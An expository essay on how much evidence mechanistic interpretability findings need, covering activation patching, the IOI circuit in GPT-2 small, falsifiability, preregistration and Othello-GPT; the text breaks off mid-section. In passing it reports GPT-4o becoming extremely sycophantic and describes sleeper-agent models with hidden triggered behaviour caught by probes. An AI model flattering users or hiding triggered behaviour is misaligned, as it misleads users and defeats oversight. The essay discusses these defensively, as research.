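# Rigour and speed in mechanistic interpretability research: how much evidence a finding needs

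## What mechanistic interpretability claims, and what counts as evidence

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but training itself sets the millions or billions of numbers (parameters) that determine what the network does, so researchers try to work out afterwards which parts do what. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for that knowledge, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, editing their behaviour, and predicting how they will act in untested situations. The paper divides the work into breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Researchers disagree about how much testing a finding needs before publication.

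### The parts of a language model

Most current work is on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn adds to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream.

Two kinds of component write to this stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text: a head working at one position puts a weight on each position up to that point, which is what "attending" means, and copies information from the positions with high weights. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

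$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list the token started with. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can ask what one head contributed to it. After the last layer the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the network makes it as the next word.

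The numbers a network computes at a given layer while processing an input are its activations. Parameters stay fixed after training; activations change with every input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often take it to be a direction in the activations, so that moving along the direction means more of the property. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This is the problem that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary $D$. In the standard version, training minimises

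$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the coefficients $z$, which pushes most of them to zero.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

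### Ablation and activation patching

Probes and SAEs only read activations. To find out what a component does, researchers change it and watch the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a value resampled from another input.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Call this the clean prompt. Swapping the giver, so that Mary gave the drink, yields a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt but pastes in one component's activation from the clean run. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that activation carried something relevant. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*,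 give the usual score for a component $k$:

$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted prompt, and $F$ a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Many researchers then divide this raw score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, $F(M(x_{\text{clean}})) - F(M(x_{\text{corr}}))$. Suppose the clean run gives 3, the corrupted run −3 and the patched run 0. The raw score is 3 and the normalised score is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that the normalised score can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and that it is hard to work with when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

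The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), pasting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the clean ones they replace. The results can differ, for example if two heads do the same job in parallel. Corrupting one may then change nothing, although restoring either would bring the behaviour back. The choice of $F$ also affects the results. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, one token position appeared more important measured by probability than by logit difference.

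### A worked example: the circuit for indirect objects

The sentence about Mary and John comes from one of the field's best-known findings. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences with the name of the person who receives the object. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts for it by filling 15 templates with random names, places and things.

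Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Both figures compare only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small got the expected word right 79.7% of the time. So the circuit accounts for the difference between the two names' logits, which is somewhat less than accounting for how the model completes the sentence.

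Wang and colleagues looked for the heads by working backwards from the output with a refinement they named path patching. It replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen destination with values from a prompt that has three unrelated names, and leaves the head's routes through other heads unchanged. They found 26 heads in seven classes, most of which fit a simple procedure of finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Three duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Four induction heads, which rely on two previous token heads, detect the same repetition by another route. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention on "John". Three name mover heads then copy the name that still has the attention, "Mary", to the output.

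The remaining two classes fit the recipe less neatly. Two negative name mover heads lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes. The researchers found the eight backup name mover heads when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had missed no similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads did the copying instead. Someone who ran only that ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

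Even the circuit's size takes care to state. Its 26 heads are 18% of the 144 in the model, but Wang and colleagues counted pairs of a head and a token position, and the circuit contains 1.1% of those. In the listing of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads, not 26.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, with every head outside it replaced by its average activation. They averaged the activations over the prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice.

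Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the effect.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If a model ran two copies of a mechanism side by side, a circuit with only one of them could pass for faithful. The remedy is to remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the model and see whether they still agree:

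$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C$$

There are too many subsets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search for large gaps, adding one head at a time, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the entire effect. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

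Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to the task. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 10 of layer 8 reduces the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a large drop. For two of the backup heads, the change is from 0.45 to 0.41. Removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, but that is a low threshold, and the researchers could choose a favourable set for each head.

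The comparison with a cruder circuit is perhaps the most instructive result in the paper. This naive circuit had 13 heads and left out the backup and negative heads, among others, yet its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the wrong circuit. The naive circuit was less complete when tested with random sets and whole classes of heads, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

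Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their study. They studied only attention heads, although knocking out every MLP after the first turns the logit difference negative, to −1.1. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They did test the prediction that, if the model works by spotting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse it. With such a sentence, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John".

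In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the paper's result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Later studies found that the circuit's scores depend on how the analysis is done. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reported that on altered prompts, some attention heads behave differently in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

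### A scale of claims

"GPT-2 small has a circuit for indirect objects" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from activations on new inputs and beats a probe trained on random labels | Whether the network uses it |
| The component affects the output | Ablating or patching it changes a stated metric, and doing the same to random components changes it less | Whether other parts do the same job, and whether the effect holds on other prompts |
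| These components suffice | They reproduce the behaviour with everything else ablated, on new prompts, and better than random sets of equal size | Whether a different set would do as well |
| This is the only good explanation | A search for rival explanations, and evidence that rules them out | Rivals outside the search |

Evidence for the claim in one row does not establish the claim in the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate this with refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer has an effect under the conditions tested. That result does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect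 would persist under a new method of getting around refusals.

Presence is the easiest claim to support, but a flexible enough probe can support it falsely by finding patterns in noise. Researchers therefore compare the probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones, and Barez and colleagues call the difference the probe's selectivity. Presence is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off, in which simple linear probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. Such a probe can be a useful alarm even if nobody knows how the behaviour works.

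The IOI evidence that the heads affect the output is good. Wang and colleagues intervened on the heads and also compared the name movers with ordinary heads. They tested whether a head copies whatever name it attends to, and the name movers succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Interventions can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described how patching part of an activation can produce an interpretability illusion, a well-supported explanation that is wrong about what the network computes.

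Sufficiency is harder to show. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Circuits seldom meet all these criteria fully. Barez and colleagues estimate that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which still uses the criteria from the IOI work, 79 heads kept about 60% of the effect under study, while a random set of about the same size did roughly as badly as no heads at all. An enlarged set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, so it is sufficient but can hardly be a faithful copy of what the whole model does.

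Readers tend to assume that a reported explanation is unique, but researchers almost never test this. The natural test would use a network small enough to search exhaustively, though more searching can also turn up more rival explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that each replicated a model's behaviour with zero error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. This is called non-identifiability, which means that incompatible explanations fit the available evidence equally well. The IOI paper gives strong evidence that particular heads matter and partial evidence that 26 of them suffice with the MLPs left running. It gives no evidence that the circuit is unique, and its title appropriately refers to "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

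### Early posting and its risks

Each step up this scale takes time, and researchers disagree about who should spend it and when. The case for posting early is that others can use, check and correct an idea while it is still rough. The IOI circuit, for example, appeared with checks missing and a reported failure on a completeness test, and researchers were still using its task and criteria four years later. Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from starting free-form, when nobody yet knows what good practice is, but they think researchers in this one have now learned enough to set standards. They worry that others will build on findings that nobody can compare or certify. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that each was partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare.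 Barez and colleagues add that judging explanations more on understandability than on faithfulness rewards persuasive explanations over true ones. But they concede that their proposed protocol, which covers five dimensions of quality and includes studies with human users, could be too expensive for large-scale work.

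## What critics from language processing and explainable AI ask for

Critics complained about weak evidence in interpretability before Chris Olah introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. Many complaints of this kind come from two neighbouring fields, natural language processing (NLP) and explainable AI. NLP is the study of computer systems that handle human language, and its researchers were already analysing the insides of language models by 2016. Explainable AI covers attempts to explain any kind of machine-learning system, to experts or to the people its outputs affect.

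### Two communities on one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the split between NLP researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community to a historical accident. In 2020, researchers usually interpreted image classifiers with saliency maps, which are heatmaps that mark the parts of a picture that most influence the network's answer. Trust in these maps was falling, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from them. Studying circuits was new in computer vision. But in 2021 the circuits researchers moved on to language models, where NLP researchers had already spent years studying attention heads and single neurons and using probes and causal interventions.

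The newcomers to interpretability mostly came from outside NLP, and many joined because they feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know this community existed. When its papers began appearing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers ignored earlier work. Jacob Andreas remarked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who had helped to found the main NLP workshop on interpretability, objected that one paper did not engage with about five years of research on its topic.

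Some critics want earlier work to be credited. A popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda attributed activation patching to a paper from that year, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safety himself, listed more cases in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, part of the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. For example, mechanistic interpretability researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things "polysemantic" and explain them by "superposition". Other deep-learning researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and had developed methods against it. Casper worried that the two groups were now working on one problem without finding each other's papers. In the comments, one reader defended reinventing and reframing as valuable in themselves, and another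 thought "reinventing" was far too strong a word for at least one of Casper's examples.

Neglecting the controls that earlier research developed seems more serious than failing to credit that research. A finding can be sound even if its paper skips the related work, but the skipped papers may describe a check that would have shown the finding to be wrong. NLP researchers learned that probes need baselines from embarrassing results in which some probes appeared to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders are open to several of the same objections as probes, including the lack of causal grounding.

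Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with explaining, through work on induction heads, how pairs of attention heads interact. Earlier studies had described heads one at a time. They also credit the newcomers with most of the field's new popularity. The two groups have since mixed more. NLP researchers speak at mechanistic interpretability workshops, and Casper co-wrote the open-problems paper by Sharkey and colleagues with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reading habits may have changed less, since popular tutorials as of 2024 often began their history of language-model interpretability in 2021 or 2022.

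### What the words mean

Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic". In the strict technical sense, research is mechanistic if it uncovers causal mechanisms in the network's intermediate representations. In the loose technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies. A third meaning covers whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces. NLP researchers have also adopted the label because it appeals to students and funders, so in its broadest sense it covers all interpretability research. The resulting classifications can be odd. For example, Nanda's guide classed activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper it credited with the method.

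A reader who takes "mechanistic" in its strict sense will assume that somebody ran a causal test, but researchers who use the word loosely may not have run one. Some researchers want a still narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field, including the work on induction heads, would not meet that definition.

The term "interpretability" had the same problem earlier. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and that researchers wanted interpretability for reasons as different as trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. Lipton asked researchers to define the term each time they claim a model is interpretable. For explanations given after the fact, Lipton also asked them to state the objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

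Lipton's test case was the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A reader can follow this arithmetic and still draw the wrong conclusion from a weight. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or immune deficiency. Lipton also warned about optimising explanations for plausibility. One research group had trained a second model to explain a game-playing system's moves in the words human players would use, but the training did not ensure that its explanations described how the system chose its moves.

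Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find similar confusion in the field's current vocabulary. Researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment, and for the thing inside the network that encodes it, such as a direction in the activations. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. An experiment may show what a model represents without showing how the model stores it, or the reverse.

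Their best example concerns lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes and found that they often relied on something that only correlated with truth in the training data. They also argued that a belief has to guide what its owner does, so reading truth off the activations is not enough to show that the model believes anything. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and shifted the activations along the probe's direction, which made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false. The argument about the meaning of "belief" helped to produce a better experiment. "Deception" remains harder, because philosophers usually take it to require an intention to mislead,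 and researchers dispute whether models have intentions.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. If networks are similar, demanding a unique explanation is sometimes a mistake. This is a reason to accept compatible descriptions at different levels, but not two incompatible accounts of what the same attention heads do.

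The demand for fixed definitions has made the least progress. Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that few researchers use "mechanistic" in its strict sense, and a year later Williams and colleagues were still separating the different meanings of "feature".

### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked for hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They thought the field relied too much on intuition, and on pictures in particular, because a striking picture makes people feel they understand the network whether or not the picture reflects it. They advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

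Two failures lay behind this. The first involved saliency maps, many of which hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's trained parameters with random ones. In one study, people who saw the maps were also no better at predicting a network's answers to questions about images, and in another they were only slightly better.

The second failure concerned selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one kind of input than to others. A neuron that fires for cats may not be important for recognising them. Some studies found that networks with more selective neurons generalised no better, or even worse. Removing a famous "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, barely affected the network's ability to label sentiment. However, another study found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less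 selective ones.

Leavitt and Morcos showed what they wanted by improving one hypothesis in steps:

| Grade | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons | It can fail, but finding such neurons does not show that the network needs them, and some may arise by chance |
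| Average | If selectivity in neurons is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | It names a causal test and the expected result |
| Strong | Ablating curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if networks rely more on patterns across neurons, removing such a pattern will lower it further | It predicts how the effect will vary and sets two explanations against each other |

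Even the strong version has a weakness that Leavitt and Morcos had pointed out themselves. Ablation shows what happens when a neuron is removed from a network that learned to work with it, but not whether networks need to learn selective neurons at all. To test that, they had trained networks with a penalty on selectivity in an earlier study. The networks still performed well without it, and some improved.

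The IOI study looks fairly good by this standard. Its prediction that an extra "Mary" would confuse GPT-2 small could have failed, and the extra "John" served as a control. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that causal and mechanistic work generally meets the standard better than older methods did. They consider its hypotheses weakly to moderately falsifiable, but think it still falls short of what debugging a model would require. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

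They illustrate the last problem with an imaginary translation model. Translating "the doctor" into Spanish requires a gender, and suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model produce the masculine form. The neuron may respond correctly to men, or it may respond to doctors, which would make the model biased. However carefully the researcher intervenes, tests can't distinguish these possibilities unless they include a sentence about a woman doctor or a man with another job.

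Casper raises a related worry about circuits, citing a 2020 experiment in which Ramanujan and colleagues took networks with random weights and deleted weights that hurt performance on a task. The remaining subnetworks could do the task without any training of their weights. Researchers who look for a circuit by deleting everything a behaviour does not seem to need are doing something similar, so they may partly be building the circuit they report. Casper accepted in the comments that such a subnetwork might generalise. The objection was that its behaviour in isolation does not show what it does inside the full network.

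The field has partly met this demand. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that claims about attention heads now come with causal validation more often than before. But they also found that current work rarely refers to causality, which fits how the meaning of "mechanistic" has drifted.

### Usefulness on real tasks

A hypothesis can be falsifiable and true but still useless. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and called the state of research "largely unproductive". They complained that researchers mistook hypotheses for conclusions and showcased their best cases, and that experts had spent many hours explaining networks that did very simple things.

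The survey ranked ways of evaluating an interpretability method. In the weakest, someone looks at an image that strongly excites a neuron and declares the neuron a dog detector. A better way is to predict that the neuron will respond more to pictures with dogs than to pictures without, and then check. The best is to use the finding, for example to design an input that fools the network or to edit the network so that its behaviour changes as predicted. The survey also recommended a test in which one person plants a flaw in a network and others try to find it using an interpretability tool. Because the right answer is known, the test allows a fair comparison between methods. The survey expressed hope that shared benchmarks would do for interpretability what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, had done for image recognition.

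Casper argued that to explain a network mechanistically, someone has to come up with a program that matches what the network does. People can do this by hand when the task is easy, but if a person can easily write the program, the task doesn't need a neural network. Completing a sentence with whichever name has occurred only once is arguably such a task. Casper therefore expected hand-made explanations of toy problems to help little with dangerous behaviour in advanced systems, and wanted researchers to automate the search for hypotheses.

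A commenter replied that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that solved real problems. Casper agreed, but saw no clear trend towards competitive engineering tools after six years of work on circuits. That is a fair complaint about results so far, but it cannot show that further work would be wasted. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Casper asked for a mix of basic and applied research, with more weight on applications if powerful AI might arrive soon.

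The fullest reply comes from Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on both language and interpretability. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of looking inside image classifiers to find one that set a record on ImageNet. Later, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Potts also counts the informal analysis behind many other advances, such as better ways of representing word position in transformers. Although this makes the list more impressive, it weakens his claim, because if any careful look at a network counts as interpretability, the field's record is little evidence for the value of studying circuits or sparse autoencoders. Lipton's request for a definition applies here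 too.

Potts concedes that interpretability still has no safety success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, they did not use circuit analysis. Potts thinks someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now, while investing in interpretability for when such tests stop working. Potts still wants the field to stay creative and chaotic, with wild experiments alongside careful theory.

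The demand for usefulness has changed a leading group's work more visibly than any other demand. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards problems on current models, using measurable proxy tasks to show whether a method helps. This comes close to what Räuker and colleagues asked for, but it leaves the demand for true explanations partly unmet, because a tool can help people find a planted flaw even if its account of the network is wrong.

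## Exploring quickly, then testing a fixed hypothesis

Exploratory research looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, on data that nobody used to form it. The critics from language processing and explainable AI mostly asked for more confirmation, but researchers who begin studying an unfamiliar network rarely have a hypothesis worth confirming, so they start by exploring. Problems arise when they move from one kind of research to the other without noticing or without telling their readers.

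### Nanda's four stages

*My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. The goal of ideation is to choose a fruitful problem. During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information about the problem, which Nanda calls "surface area". Understanding means finding enough evidence to be convinced of some key hypotheses, and distillation means reducing the results to a few well-supported claims and communicating them.

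Nanda urges speed during exploration because each experiment suggests the next one, so experiments can't run side by side and the project's pace depends on how long each takes. He advises trying quick, rough versions first, on small models and little data, and choosing whatever yields the most information per hour. It is fine to study a single prompt in depth, or to believe something false for a while, provided the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. Too much scepticism at this stage also does harm, because someone who won't follow up an unproven idea will never design the experiment that could test it. The bigger danger is becoming attached to one or two ideas, and Nanda thinks researchers should usually put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View, he called this undirected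 exploring his most productive way of working.

In the understanding stage, Nanda wants researchers to use numbers instead of case studies, choose cases at random when case studies are unavoidable, and ask which of two hypotheses makes an observation more likely. Suppose an attention head looks back at the earlier name in 90% of prompts. This fits the hypothesis that the head tracks names, but if a head that tracks any capitalised word would do the same, the observation doesn't favour either hypothesis. Nanda often dismisses papers because they never tested a simple, boring explanation of their results. His impression, which isn't based on a count, is that at least half of papers are basically useless because they lack scepticism.

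The stages describe how one experienced researcher, Nanda, works and teaches. He offers no evidence that following them reduces mistakes, and he expects researchers to return to exploration when a test goes badly. Researchers can most easily mix up exploring and testing when they make that return.

### How exploration contaminates a test

Imagine a researcher who patches activations at each of a model's 12 layers, scores every patch with three different metrics, and reports the best of the 36 results. Suppose there is no real effect, and each result has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be

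$$1 - 0.95^{36} \approx 0.84$$

Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Dropping awkward prompts has a similar effect. Honest researchers can make this mistake because each choice usually has a sensible reason, even though they found that reason only after seeing the result.

The easiest remedy is to choose the layer, metric and wording on one set of prompts, then run the test once on another. If the researcher revises the hypothesis after a failure, the second set has become exploratory too, and the next test needs a third. Held-out prompts from the same template may share its quirks, so prompts from new templates make a stronger test.

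Researchers can also write down their predictions, and the score that would count as success, before running anything. In preregistration, the formal version of this, they deposit a dated plan and report the results against it. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires a main outcome, a statistical test and a decision rule for every confirmatory analysis. Researchers must also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompt versions they tried and which models they used. This disclosure is useful because a plan can look strict even when its writers already know roughly what will happen.

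*Before the Choice* (2026) shows how a fixed plan can keep researchers from claiming a positive result. The study tested whether a language model represents a choice before making it. The researchers froze a probe's settings, held out 300 families of test scenarios, and required the probe to beat four baselines. On 293 pairs of scenarios, the probe was right about both members of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with about 2.8% for guessing. It beat one baseline, which scored zero, but not the other three, one of which scored 19.5%. Without the plan, the researchers could have reported the one baseline the probe beat and left out the rest.

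A pilot does no harm if the plan accounts for it. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) studied automatic scores for explanations of neurons. The researchers ran a pilot on 40 neurons, then wrote out three possible outcomes before extending it. They added later results to the plan without changing its rules, and listed a follow-up they never ran.

Readers may still have to trust researchers about when they fixed their plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository records when its plan was frozen. The published digital fingerprint of the file lets readers check a copy of the plan but can't prove when it was written. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem. The researchers tried their analysis on 14 existing models, preregistered it in March 2026, and ran the confirmatory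 test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They couldn't have seen the test results in advance because the model did not exist yet. Interpretability researchers could do the same with the next release in a family of open models.

None of this helps if the test is too easy to pass. In his interview, Nanda describes a habit that requires no paperwork. When an experiment goes suspiciously well, he worries about wishful thinking and looks for experiments that would disprove the result.

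### What fixed thresholds changed in one study

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four thresholds before analysing a small transformer trained on nested brackets. A specification of how the network worked had to match its outputs and weights, and predict the effects of patching or ablating its components. McCann then applied the same specification to four more training runs of the same design.

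| What the specification had to match | Threshold | Original network | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (KL divergence, a distance between probabilities) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a miss | three of four passed |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0, a trivial pass | 0.264 to 0.298, all failed |
| Effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9996, a trivial pass | 0.52 to 0.69, all failed |
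| Effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | 0.9997, a trivial pass | the same measurement as for patching |

The passes in the third column are very weak evidence. The specification was a lightly rearranged copy of the trained network with labels attached, so its weights were bound to match. McCann's original plan for the patching test used a fast gradient-based approximation, whose correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five runs. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors. With this method, the test could not fail on the original network. McCann explains all this and tells readers not to count these passes as evidence about the mechanism.

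The thresholds did change how McCann treated failure. McCann reported the output score as a miss, at 1.74 times the limit, and traced most of it to the part of the output that counts how deeply the brackets are nested. The failures on the other runs were more useful. Those networks gave nearly the same outputs, but predictions about components did not carry over. McCann proposed that separately trained networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one run reconstructed another run's activations worse than guessing their average would, and a single rotation restored most of the lost accuracy. The same happened across nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann credits the thresholds for this finding because they "made failures sharp instead of negotiable".

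But none of the four thresholds concerned rotation. McCann formed the rotation hypothesis after the failures, and its support comes from repeating the analysis on new models. This is decent evidence, but the abstract blurs the difference between it and a pre-registered test by describing the findings as validated "via a pre-registered four-bar operational framework". McCann also describes a change to the training procedure as the one deviation from the original plan, but reports three others: a smaller test sample, a different predictor and a different kind of specification. Fixing the thresholds in advance means much less if the researcher can make changes like these to what is being measured.

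### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of quick exploration correcting a formal paper involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with no description of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

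To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square as "black", "white" or "empty" from the activations. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time. On an untrained network they were wrong about 27% of the time, so training had made little difference. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got the error down to 1.7%, compared with around 25% on the untrained network.

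Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the new board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. They concluded that the network represents the board and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

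This was careful work, with a baseline and a demanding causal test. Its last conclusion, if right, would have been a problem for a field that often treats features as directions in the activations. Nanda spent about 20 hours on the question in 2023, as he describes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He suspected that such powerful methods could mislead. While patching activations, he noticed neurons that fired on alternate moves. One of them responded to white on square D1 and black on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, so it tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

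A little algebra explains why the linear probes failed. Let $s$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = s \times t$$

If the network stores $s$ as a direction, that direction represents black on one move and white on the next. No weighted sum of $s$ and $t$ gives their product, so a linear probe trained on all moves can't recover the colour. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do this.

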